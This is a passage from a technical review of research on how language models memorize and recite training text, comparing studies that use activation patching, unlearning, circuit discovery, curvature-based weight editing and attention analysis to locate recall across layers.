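Pruning either end of a Pythia model removes much of its recall, as expected if recall uses weights throughout the model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts go further and argue that no specific weights or mechanisms are responsible for recitation. On their account, a model rebuilds a memorized passage one token at a time, largely with the features it uses to predict any other text, so there is no separate memory to find and remove.

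### Training with and without a passage

Most studies of memorization compare memorized text with other text in a single model, so differences between the texts can distort the results. Huang, Yang and Potts instead compared two models on the same text. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint. The control model trained on the next part of the Pile. The other trained on the same data, except that a few new passages replaced original sequences at regular intervals. These passages came from documents published after the Pile was collected, and they checked that none shared more than 50 characters with it.

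They also shuffled the tokens in the passages, which usually made them much harder to memorize. Shuffling should make little difference if a model recalls text mainly by looking it up under its unusual words. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage at best, and about 5 of a shuffled one. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints, which predict ordinary text better, memorized longer stretches than earlier ones.

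Pythia-6.9B also recites some sequences that are very rare in its training data. When the researchers sorted these by hand, 54% were filled-in templates, 21% were variants of familiar text, 17% followed a repeating or counting pattern, and 8% combined common patterns. Checkpoints saved before the model reached such a sequence in training could already produce it or something close to it.

This evidence shows that general language ability helps a model recite, but it would also help a model with a dedicated memory. A model has less to memorize in an ordinary passage because it can already guess part of it. In a sample of 2,000 memorized tokens, the control model predicted about a quarter correctly without having trained on the passages, so a dedicated memory would need to supply only the rest.

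### How far the prefix reaches

To find where the model holds the information that leads to a continuation, Huang, Yang and Potts used activation patching. They replaced the residual stream at one prefix token, after one layer, with the vector from the same place in an unrelated text. Then they checked whether the model still predicted the next memorized token. They repeated this for every prefix position and layer, and for successive tokens of the continuation. Their score for how much token t depends on the prefix amounts to

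d(t) = 1 − min p(j, k)

where p(j, k) is the share of replacements at position j after layer k that leave the prediction intact. If the most damaging replacement leaves it intact 30% of the time, the score is 0.7. The formula in the paper has a maximum in place of the minimum, but that must be a slip. The researchers note that the first token always scores 1, because replacing the last layer's vector at the end of the prefix always destroys the prediction, and this is true only with the minimum.

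In Pythia-160M, the share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the continuation went on. The paper plots the decline without giving an overall percentage. Tokens that didn't depend on the prefix often depended on nearby grammar. For example, an object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer words. This is consistent with the rare-token head in GPT-Neo.

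Most of the tokens that did depend on the prefix relied on vectors from the middle layers. After layer 4 of the 12-layer model, a token still depended on about one prefix position on average. Huang, Yang and Potts take this as a sign that the model uses abstract features of the prefix rather than its exact words. They saw a similar pattern in Pythia-6.9B.

Their rewordings of the opening of *Harry Potter* fit this view, because recall of the passage doesn't seem to depend on any single name or phrase. Pythia-6.9B still continued the passage correctly when "Mr and Mrs Dursley" became "The Dursley family", and when "Privet Drive" became "Oak Street". It failed when only the surname changed to Weasley, but succeeded when the address was reworded too.

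However, a token that doesn't depend on the prefix may still come from memory. By the tenth token of a continuation, the model's input includes nine memorized tokens, which can serve as a new prefix. The researchers also replaced only one vector at a time. If two positions carried the same information, replacing either one alone would change nothing, so the token would look independent of both.

### Moving internal states into the control model

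Another experiment is better evidence that recall uses the same mechanisms as ordinary prediction. Huang, Yang and Potts took the model that had memorized a passage and copied its vectors at the prefix tokens into the control model. The two models had nearly identical training, so vectors from one mostly work in the other. Copying the last layer's residual stream made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85% of cases. These tests excluded tokens the control model could predict by itself.

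The researchers then measured how much a layer's own weights mattered. For an MLP layer, they compared three success rates:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

For p_none, the MLP processes the control model's input. For p_in, it processes the memorizing model's input, still with the control model's weights. For p_out, its output is also taken from the memorizing model. If p_none, p_in and p_out were 20%, 44% and 60%, R would be (44 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.6. The control model's weights would then reproduce 60% of the layer's effect, although they were never trained on the passage.

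R was above 0.5 in most attention and MLP layers. It was only about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. Huang, Yang and Potts think these components probably store memorized information, but even there the control model's weights could account for part of the recall.

Copying vectors at a single layer made the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, and almost never four. The model therefore has to retrieve more of the passage as it writes, using weights that the control model lacks, because the prefix doesn't create one internal state that contains the whole continuation. But the model could still use the same few layers to retrieve every token.

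These experiments also introduced the passages late in training, at step 80,000 of 143,000 for the models used in the patching. A model that has already learned a lot of language may reuse more of that learning than a model that memorizes a passage early in training.

### Unlearning one prompt

If recall has no weights of its own, it should be hard to delete a passage without harming the model. Huang, Yang and Potts tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, two of them from the study by Stoehr and colleagues. Each method tried to stop the model from continuing a particular 50-token prefix. The researchers then tried roughly 1,000 altered prefixes per passage, moving the start or end of the prefix or replacing words with similar ones. These are the average numbers of matching tokens after unlearning:

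| Unlearning method | Original prefix | Start or end moved | Words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the loss, all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Raising the loss, highest-gradient 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Pruning 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56% with the two methods that raise the loss. Pruning was more robust, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when the prefix changed.

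The comparison is harsh on the unlearning methods, because it sets the best of many attempts with altered prefixes against a single attempt with the original prefix. Some altered prefixes also included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. Still, a model that had lost a passage shouldn't be able to finish it from any of these prompts. The methods had mostly just stopped the model from reciting the text when given the original prefix. That is a serious problem for unlearning but weak evidence about layers, since a passage stored in a single layer could also survive training against one prompt.

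### Starting and sustaining a recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran studied connections instead of layers. They treated GPT-Neo 125M as a network of about 32,500 connections among its heads, MLPs, input and output, and searched it for circuits, which are small sets of connections that account for a particular behaviour. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model reproduces perfectly and shortened each prefix until the model failed to reproduce the passage. This gave them prompts where a single token determines whether the model follows the memorized text.

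One such prompt describes a South Korean fencer. The memorized text continues with a full stop, but the model gives "who" a higher probability. To study how a recitation starts, the researchers paired this prompt with a similar sentence about a sprinter. The model had not memorized that sentence, but it predicts a full stop after it. The researchers copied internal activations from the sprinter prompt into the fencer prompt. Copying along 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, had 95% of the effect of copying everything.

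One experiment on how a recitation continues compared the model's next predictions after either the memorized token or the model's preferred token was added to the same prompt. A circuit of 14 connections was enough to account for the difference.

The starting circuit also controlled continuation. When the researchers disrupted its 141 connections, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 13%, about the same as when they replaced every activation. The 14-connection sustaining circuit had only 41% of the desired effect on starting, but a larger sustaining circuit had 73%. Lasy, Knees and Woltran's conclusion that circuits which only sustain a recitation can't start one is therefore a little too strong.

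They found both circuits in Wikipedia text and then tried them on three other parts of the Pile. The table shows how often, in percent, the model's top prediction was the memorized token:

| Condition | GitHub code | Enron emails | Common Crawl web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the memorized path | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Same, starting circuit disrupted | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Same, sustaining circuit disrupted | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
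| After a wrong token | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Same, starting circuit restored | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |
| Same, sustaining circuit restored | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |

Disrupting the circuits stopped recitation almost everywhere, but restoring them brought back only part of it. The researchers suggest that recitation may start differently for different kinds of text. They also propose that a small trigger controls when the model recites, and that the model stores the text itself more widely.

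The study doesn't report which layers the connections are in. A circuit of 141 connections could be in a few layers or spread across all 12, so the results aren't evidence against some layers having a special role. The circuits may not be specific to memory either. The sprinter sentence is not memorized, so the connections that carry its full stop into the fencer prompt may just carry whatever makes a full stop likely. In the continuation test, the two prompts differ by one token, and 14 connections may be enough to pass on which token it was. Lasy, Knees and Woltran were sceptical of such a small circuit. Their results no longer held when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompts, so the circuits depend heavily on how the pairs were built.

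### Earlier work on wrong labels

The same argument arose earlier about classifiers, which assign a label to an image or text. Researchers can make a classifier memorize by mislabelling some training examples, since no general rule predicts the wrong labels. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) contradicted the common view that image classifiers do this memorizing in their last few layers. The researchers reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave the memorized wrong answers, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

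Memorization can be concentrated in a few units that are spread over several layers. In one image classifier, Maini and colleagues had to switch off an average of 5.1 neurons or channels to change the answer for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over several layers.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a similar test on text. They trained four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed, then swapped in layers from models trained on the correct labels. For most combinations of model and task, replacing any single layer reversed fewer than 15% of the memorized answers. To reverse all the memorized answers, they had to replace 7 to 10 neighbouring layers in the two tasks they examined most closely, which were classifying sentiment in film reviews and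 judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The layers didn't matter equally, though. Replacing the lower six layers kept the mislabelled examples from moving to their wrong class in all 12 tasks, while replacing the upper six did so in only a few. Dankers and Titov's explanation is that the model's internal vectors for a mislabelled example drift toward its wrong class gradually, from the first layers onward, and that this drift is easier to stop early.

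Dankers returned to the question in the 2025 thesis and found that the middle layers of a 24-layer model mattered most, perhaps because training on the classification tasks changes the lowest layers of deeper models less. The thesis describes memorization as cooperation between layers, in which lower layers may influence higher ones, but only if training has made the higher layers responsive to them. Dankers considers the debate over early and late layers still open and warns that a whole layer may be too coarse a unit of analysis. The experiments tested single wrong labels learned in a short final stage of training, which may not behave like 50-token passages learned from a large collection of text.

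### Directions instead of layers

If whole layers are too coarse, memorization might be easier to separate within each weight matrix. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) splits matrices into parts according to how many texts seem to depend on them. It measures this by curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in a given direction.

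A memorized passage has high curvature, because small changes to certain weights ruin the prediction. But different passages are sensitive to different directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has a curvature of 2, so the direction that matters for one memorized passage looks almost flat.

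The method starts by running the model on about 20 million tokens. For a weight matrix W in an MLP, the researchers record the vectors going in and the gradients at the output. From these they compute the main directions of the inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and the main directions of the gradients, u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. They can then write the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

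W = Σ c(i, j) · uᵢvⱼᵀ, where c(i, j) = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each part reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, which is large when inputs often point along vⱼ and the loss responds strongly to changes along uᵢ. The researchers keep the highest-curvature parts that together make up 60% of the total, set the rest to zero and rebuild the matrix. The method doesn't need a list of passages to delete, but the researchers did use known memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

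In the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested it on training passages with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation, and on famous historical quotes with the last eight tokens missing. The edit had these effects:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Historical quotes completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
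| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions, no source text | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions, source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Only 8.8% of the training passages came out even three-quarters correct, so the loss of recall went beyond one wrong token in 48. A competing method, which learns to delete a given list of passages, did nearly as well on the training passages but left 60% of the quotes intact.

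The edit left logical reasoning almost intact but impaired arithmetic. In one maths problem, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Its recall of rare facts also fell more than its recall of common ones, with accuracy on the chief executives of companies falling by 78%. It could still continue some very common text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution, but not "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*.

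These results weaken the claim that recall is inseparable from general ability. A model can lose most of its ability to recite memorized text and still reason logically, although its perplexity rises by 20%. Recall does seem to share weights with arithmetic and factual knowledge, or at least to use similarly specialized directions.

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from the researchers' company, Goodfire, describes low curvature as a signature of memorization wherever in the model it occurs. But the edit did depend on location. Merullo and colleagues tried early, middle and deep layers, singly and in groups of up to three, and settled on three neighbouring layers in the upper part of the model. They think memorization is probably highly distributed, but also write that the relevant directions can be localized to some early and late layers.

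The curvature calculation may not be essential either. As a comparison, the researchers removed the matrices' weakest directions in layer 21 alone, using no data to identify them. Exact recitation fell to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotes, with a perplexity of 22.5. Editing one layer was therefore enough to disrupt most recall, although this doesn't mean the text was stored there.

### Spread widely but unevenly

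Researchers who favour particular layers can accept most of this evidence. Their position requires only that some layers contribute more than others, which can be true even if every layer contributes something. Stoehr and colleagues, for instance, describe memorization as spread over many components, even though the lower third of GPT-Neo's layers has twice the upper third's share of the gradient for memorized paragraphs.

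The studies that argue recall is spread widely across layers also contain signs that the spread is uneven. Huang, Yang and Potts single out four components as likely stores, all in layers 1 to 4 of 12, and note that this agrees with the gradient results. Dankers cites their paper as evidence that interventions in the lower layers are better at preventing recitation. Recall can also be spread over layers but depend on very few weights, as Eichin and colleagues found when they nearly eliminated it in Pythia-1B by zeroing a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

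This reply answers the claim that layers don't matter, but accepting it means giving up the simplest version of localization, in which removing the right layer removes the passage. Dankers points out that an edit can change a model's output without erasing the information behind it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit erased anything. When they moved the start or end of the prefixes, their edited model matched an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6.

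## Does the kind of memorized text decide which layers matter?

Dentan and colleagues argue that how much each layer contributes to recall varies from one passage to another, and that this explains why some researchers found memorization in the lower layers and others in the upper ones. In their view, a model can produce some passages by continuing a pattern in the prefix, which depends on the lower layers. It has to recall others from training, which depends more on the upper layers. They posted the study in 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

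### Guessed and recalled text

They started from the scheme of Prashanth and colleagues, which divides memorized text into three classes. Text with more than five copies in the training data is "recited". The rest is "reconstructed" if it follows one of two templates, a short repeating sequence or a series of increasing numbers, and "recollected" if it doesn't. Unmemorized text makes a fourth class. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model could produce a reconstructed passage without having trained on it. They also acknowledge that their two templates don't cover every predictable pattern, and that much of the recollected code follows other templates.

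Dentan and colleagues classify memorized passages without considering the number of copies. They call a passage guessed if it follows one of the two templates or if its continuation shares enough wording with its prefix, and recalled otherwise. They measure shared wording with two scores from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 on either is enough. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both halves, even with other words in between. ROUGE-3 is based on the number of three-word sequences that occur in both. If each half has 20 words, the halves must share at least 10 words in the same order or 9 of their 18 three-word sequences.

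One guessed passage is a series of drawing commands connecting R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4 and so on. Another is a list of software libraries whose lines all have nearly the same form. The older scheme classes this list as recollected because it has only five copies and its pattern matches neither of the two templates. One recalled passage, which has 783 copies in the training data, comes from a commentary on news reports about a Germanwings pilot. Its opening gives little clue to the exact wording of the rest.

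Text counts as "guessed" here only if its second half repeats wording from its first. A standard legal notice without such repetition counts as recalled, even though it may be easy to predict for a model trained on many similar notices.

### Attention patterns as images

Dentan and colleagues examined a model's attention weights to find out whether it processes these classes differently. For a 64-token passage, each head's weights form a 64-by-64 grid with one row per token. Repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in the grid because each token attends to a matching place earlier in the passage.

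The researchers treated these grids as images. They merged the heads in each layer into one grid, so a 36-layer model gave a stack of 36 grids. They then trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are commonly used to recognise images, to identify a passage's class from its stack. A CNN can detect a pattern wherever it occurs, which is useful because the same phrase can come early in one passage and late in another.

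They did this for Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and compared 54 schemes for dividing the text into classes. For each scheme, they used 4,000 passages per class for training and another 2,000 for testing. They kept the training short so that only fairly obvious differences in attention would help. They reasoned that a scheme is more likely to reflect real differences in how the model works if the CNNs can easily separate its classes.

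They scored each class with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of the class's passages that the CNNs identify, and P is the share of their labels for that class that are correct. They ranked the schemes by their lowest F1, so that one poorly defined class would count against the whole scheme. In their own scheme, the lowest score was for recalled text. The CNNs identified 88.8% of it, and 89.2% of their "recalled" labels were correct, which gives an F1 of 89.0. The table compares this scheme with some of the others, all of which also have a class for unmemorized text:

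| How the scheme divides memorized text | Total classes | Lowest F1 | Mean F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recited, reconstructed, recollected (Prashanth and colleagues) | 4 | 64.7 | 79.6 |
| Guessed, recalled (Dentan and colleagues) | 3 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| The two templates, everything else | 3 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| More than five copies, everything else | 3 | 80.8 | 85.1 |
| Code, everything else | 3 | 75.6 | 81.3 |

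Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, so Dentan and colleagues rescale the scores to put random guessing at 0 and perfect classification at 100. On this scale, their scheme scores 83.6 and the best four-class scheme scores 63.7. The scheme of Prashanth and colleagues scores about 53 after the same correction, so the number of classes explains only part of the gap.

Most of the improvement comes from merging classes, and the overlap measures add little. A scheme that keeps the two original templates and groups all other memorized text together already reaches 87.7, and its mean F1 is slightly higher than the winning scheme's.

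The older scheme was weakest on the recollected class. The CNNs labelled 67% of these passages correctly, 18% as reconstructed, 9% as recited and 6% as unmemorized. Dentan and colleagues conclude that models have no separate mechanism for recalling rare text, and that many apparently rare passages follow templates the older scheme missed. The first conclusion is too strong, because the CNNs distinguished recited from recollected passages far better than chance. This may be because the number of copies affects attention, or because frequent passages are worded differently.

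The same problem affects the distinction between guessed and recalled text. Dentan and colleagues define guessed text largely by its repetition, and repetitive text is likely to produce diagonal stripes whether or not the model has memorized it. The CNNs may therefore have detected repetition rather than memorization. The study doesn't include a class of repetitive passages that the model fails to reproduce, so it can't rule this out.

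### Tracing the classes back to layers

The researchers then worked backward from the CNNs' decisions to the attention weights behind them. For each test passage, they used guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that keeps only positive influences, to estimate how much each attention weight could push a CNN toward each class. They then calculated

C = B(correct class) − average of B(other classes)

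where B is the estimated influence of one attention weight on one class. They set negative results to zero, rescaled the rest and multiplied them by the attention weights themselves. Averaging over passages and CNNs gave each layer a score for each class.

In Pythia 12B, whose 36 layers are numbered from 1, the three classes had very different profiles. Guessed text scored highest in layer 6, where the important weights formed diagonal stripes leading back to the prefix. Layers 7 to 9 looked similar. Recalled text scored highest in layer 36, the last one. In layers 31 to 36, the important weights lay just below the main diagonal, meaning each token attended to the few tokens before it. Unmemorized text scored highest in the middle layers.

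These profiles fit the attention-bypass results of Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal. If recall depends on attention in the upper layers and ordinary prediction depends more on the middle ones, disabling attention near the top should reduce recall with little effect on ordinary prediction.

Drawing on Huang, Yang and Potts, Dentan and colleagues suggest that words in the prefix trigger a few tokens of the continuation and that the upper layers fill in the gaps from nearby words. They place the triggers' effect in the lower layers, and they don't claim that the upper layers store the passages. On this account, recalled text needs both the lower and upper layers, so its contrast with guessed text is less sharp than it appears from the profiles.

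The subtraction in the formula also limits what the profiles can show. Suppose a head in layer 2 picks out rare words in every passage, and the model can't recall anything without it. If its attention looks the same for all three classes, the CNNs can't use it to tell them apart, and layer 2 scores close to zero. Now suppose that attention in the last layer changes whenever the lower layers have already determined the next word. The last layer would then score highly even if it contributed nothing to retrieving that word.

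A high score marks a layer where attention differs between classes, which isn't necessarily where the model retrieves the text. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their method locates memorization only indirectly. They suggest repeating the bypass experiments separately for each kind of text, which would be a much more direct test.

### The argument over code

Dentan and colleagues use their distinction to explain why Stoehr and colleagues found that gradients shift toward the lower layers in GPT-Neo 125M. They examined that study's dataset and found that 54% of the samples were code. They argue that the strict syntax of code creates simple links between prefix and continuation, which the lower layers can handle.

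The kind of memorized text plausibly decides which layers matter. Two of the five memorized paragraphs that Stoehr and colleagues print are web page code. They also note that selecting paragraphs by low loss instead of exact match would have produced more code, perhaps because code leaves the model fewer ways to continue.

However, Dentan and colleagues don't specify whether the 54% refers to the memorized paragraphs or to the whole dataset, which has 28 controls for every memorized paragraph. If both groups contain about the same share of code, the presence of code alone can't explain why their gradients differ.

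Code is also a poor substitute for guessed text. In Dentan and colleagues' comparison, separating code from other memorized text gave a lowest F1 of 75.6, more than 13 points below the score for separating guessed from recalled text. Prashanth and colleagues found that recited code consists largely of standard web page elements, which a model may have memorized in the same way it memorizes a software licence.

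The dataset had also passed a filter that required at least half of a paragraph's tokens to be distinct. A 100-token paragraph whose second half repeated its first would pass only if the first 50 tokens were all different. The dataset therefore can't contain much outright copying, though looser patterns could still get through.

Ordinary English can also be partly guessable. In the subscription notice from *The Nation*, the prefix contains "get three actions in your inbox every week" and ends with another "get". The model can copy the next seven words from the prefix, but not the rest of the continuation, which contains a thank-you to the reader and an advertisement for subscriptions. A passage may therefore involve both guessing and recall, which a single label can't capture.

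The obvious test is to repeat the gradient analysis on the published paragraphs without the code, but Dentan and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Lower layers in text without code

Eichin and colleagues came closer to such a test in their 2026 study of Pythia's training. They excluded passages with repeated strings, certain characters typical of code, too many capital letters or more than five digits. Sensitivity still peaked in the lower layers, even though most of the remaining passages should count as recalled text under Dentan and colleagues' definition, for which the upper layers might be expected to stand out.

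This is good evidence that code and repetition don't fully explain the lower-layer findings. The filter was rough, though, and some templates probably passed it. For example, the invented clauses "The tenant shall notify the owner in writing" and "The buyer shall notify the seller in writing" share six of their eight words in the same order, enough for a high ROUGE-L score, but their longest common string is only three words. A filter for repeated strings might miss them, depending on its settings.

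But passages like this would have to make up much of the sample to produce the result, which seems unlikely after a filter meant to remove repetitive text. Legal and religious wording that recurs across many documents is more likely to have passed the filter. That wouldn't support Dentan and colleagues' explanation, however, because they class such text as recalled unless it also repeats within the passage.

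A better explanation for the two studies' differing results is that they measured different things. Eichin and colleagues looked at the model's trained weights, including those in the MLPs. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention weights, which the model computes afresh for every passage. Training that changes a weight in layer 1 also changes the residual stream that reaches layer 36, so it can alter the attention pattern there without changing any of layer 36's own weights. Memorizing a passage could therefore change the trained weights most in the lower layers but produce the most distinctive attention pattern in the upper ones.

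Leaving out MLPs may also matter, since Eichin and colleagues found that memorized passages reinforced themselves most there. But that can't be the whole explanation, because some of their results also showed effects in the attention of the lower layers. Until about step 20,000 of training, frequent memorized passages tended to push the model's weights in similar directions, and this similarity came largely from attention in those layers.

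Model size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The attention profiles above come from Pythia 12B, which Eichin and colleagues left out because of the compute it required. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, memorized passages agreed most in higher attention layers, which brings the two studies' findings somewhat closer. But Eichin and colleagues still emphasize the lower layers when they compare self-alignment across model sizes.

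Larger models also memorize a different mix of text, but the change is probably too small to matter much here. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected passages rose from 4.5% of memorized text in the smallest Pythia model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstructed text barely increased, and recited text remained the majority at every model size.

Both teams studied the 2.8B and 6.9B models, so researchers could apply both methods to the same passages in the same model. If recalled passages showed high sensitivity in the lower layers and distinctive attention in the upper ones, the findings would be compatible. If the sensitivity shifted to higher layers after researchers removed all guessed text, the kind of text would explain much more of the dispute.

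### Where idioms fit

Idioms are hard to place in this scheme because its rules compare a 32-token prefix with a 32-token continuation, and an idiom leaves only one word to predict. They seem closest to recalled text because they are short and mostly not repetitive. The older scheme would class common idioms as recited, since they almost certainly have more than five copies in a large training collection.

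If idioms are recalled text, Dentan and colleagues' account suggests that the upper layers should be important for them. In GPT-2, the early layers moved the memorized word to first place and the upper layers raised its probability, which fits this only in part. These results are compatible with a version of the account in which lower layers trigger the word and upper layers help complete the prediction, but they are much harder to reconcile with the idea that the upper layers retrieve the word.

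Dentan and colleagues used CNNs partly because of a pattern they noticed in idioms. When they moved an idiomatic expression to another place in a text, the individual attention weights changed, but the words of the expression still attended strongly to one another. They don't report which layers this happened in.

Other work on attention and idioms, such as Gomes's, studies what complete phrases mean. Oh and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time at the idiom's tokens and selected 20 whose removal made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. Such results can't be compared directly with results on paragraph recall.

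No published study appears to have tested idioms and paragraphs with the same method in the same model. The closest is probably the curvature experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who tested one edited model on both training passages and famous quotes. The edit reduced recall of the quotes somewhat less, but the model also had far fewer tokens to get right in the quotes. Because both tests used the same edited layers, the experiment can't show whether quotes and passages depend on different layers.

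A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of its length. For example, researchers could apply the logit lens to the last words of idioms and to single words inside memorized paragraphs, and report results separately for words the model could copy from the prefix and words it could not.

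## How memorized text differs from ordinary next-token prediction, layer by layer

Identifying what is special about memorized text requires a comparison with text the model has not memorized. Studies of ordinary prediction broadly agree that most of a model's layers collect information about the context, and that the token it finally chooses usually becomes visible with the logit lens only near the last layer.

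### Ordinary prediction across depth

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages of processing, based on deleting and swapping layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The first layers join nearby tokens into words and names. Up to about the halfway point, the model builds features of the context, but the logit lens shows little progress toward a prediction. MLP neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens then become common, peaking about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them. Deleting the first layer ruined predictions on ordinary text, while deleting middle layers did little damage.

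Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) give the most recent full account in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, which covers eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a correction, known as a tuned lens, that converts the residual stream into a form the model's final step can read. They then divided the layers into three phases according to how similar the corrections of neighbouring layers were. The last two columns show how often the model's final choice already ranks first:

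| Phase | Average share of depth | Equivalent in a 40-layer model | Ranks first, logit lens | Ranks first, trained correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | Layers 1–8 | About 1% | Rises from 20% to 35% |
| Second | 59% | Layers 9–32 | 3–10% | Rises to about 56% |
| Third | 21% | Layers 33–40 | 30–50% | Keeps rising |

In deeper models the second phase gets longer, while the other two keep roughly the same number of layers. The trained correction may make the early layers look closer to a final prediction than they are, because it learns to imitate the final output and can do some of the later layers' computation. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the plain logit lens for this reason.

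The boundaries also vary between models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses different measures and finds that Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, largely completes its initial transition by layer 4, while Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers, doesn't settle into its intermediate stage until around layer 34. These results fit poorly with a first phase of nearly constant length, and they make it risky to apply layer numbers from one model to another, even within a family.

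### Easy tokens reach first place earlier

Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses tuned lenses to follow predictions through the layers of four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, although those tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions.

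When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first became the top-ranked candidate around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some of the early matches must be coincidences, since a model that always predicts "the" in its early layers will sometimes be right. But Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the layer at which a token took first place for the last time.

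A token's position within an answer also affects the layer at which it becomes the model's top prediction. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A model that has correctly begun an answer needs fewer layers to continue it. Most tokens in a recited paragraph follow a run of correct text, so one would expect them to appear in early layers even if recall used no special mechanism.

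### A late rise in twenty models

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, by Chen, Han and Miyao, compares memorized with unmemorized text in 20 models, more than any other study here. The models come from six families: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo. The paper gives their sizes as 1 to 32 billion parameters, but its list includes two smaller Pythia models. For each model, the researchers sampled 300,000 sequences from every domain of its training data and applied the 32-token test.

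Within each family, the share of sequences a model memorized grew steadily with its size, but between families the share differed by up to 100 times. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorized nearly 10%. Pythia and StarCoder models often needed only half of the 32-token prefix, or less, to reproduce the same continuation.

Under the logit lens, the probability of both memorized and unmemorized tokens rose gradually in the early layers and then sharply in the later ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the late rise is mainly a general feature of producing output. This agrees with the third phase that Lombardo and colleagues found in ordinary text, including in OLMo2 models of the same sizes. A sharp rise in the later layers is therefore not a sign of memory, and neither is the confidence-boosting phase that Haviv and colleagues observed in idioms.

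The curves differed in height. Memorized tokens scored much higher in the later layers, often by more than 0.5, and became highly predictable well before the final layer. However, the choice of comparison text exaggerates this gap, because a sequence counted as unmemorized only if none of its 32 continuation tokens matched the model's output. The comparison therefore sets text the model predicts perfectly against text it predicts exceptionally badly, and leaves out ordinary, partly predictable text.

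### Adding noise

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, at 0.1 to 0.5 times the stream's typical size, and compared the attention heads' outputs with those from a clean run. The noise disrupted the early layers most. Similarity to the clean run generally recovered in later layers, as if the model were filtering out some of the noise, but it recovered less for memorized text. MLP outputs followed much the same pattern.

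They interpret this as evidence that memorized text depends on more sensitive pathways, and suggest that these involve specific components. But when Stoehr and colleagues replaced single prefix tokens, memorized text was harder to disrupt than control text. The two results are compatible because a memorized token usually scores so far above the alternatives that the internal vectors can change a lot before the model outputs a different token.

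Another possible explanation is that noise pushes the upper layers toward the state they would have for average text. If unmemorized text was already close to that state, it would move only a little, while any text with a very definite continuation would move further, whether or not the model had memorized it. Ruling this out would have required adding noise to text that the model predicted confidently but had not memorized.

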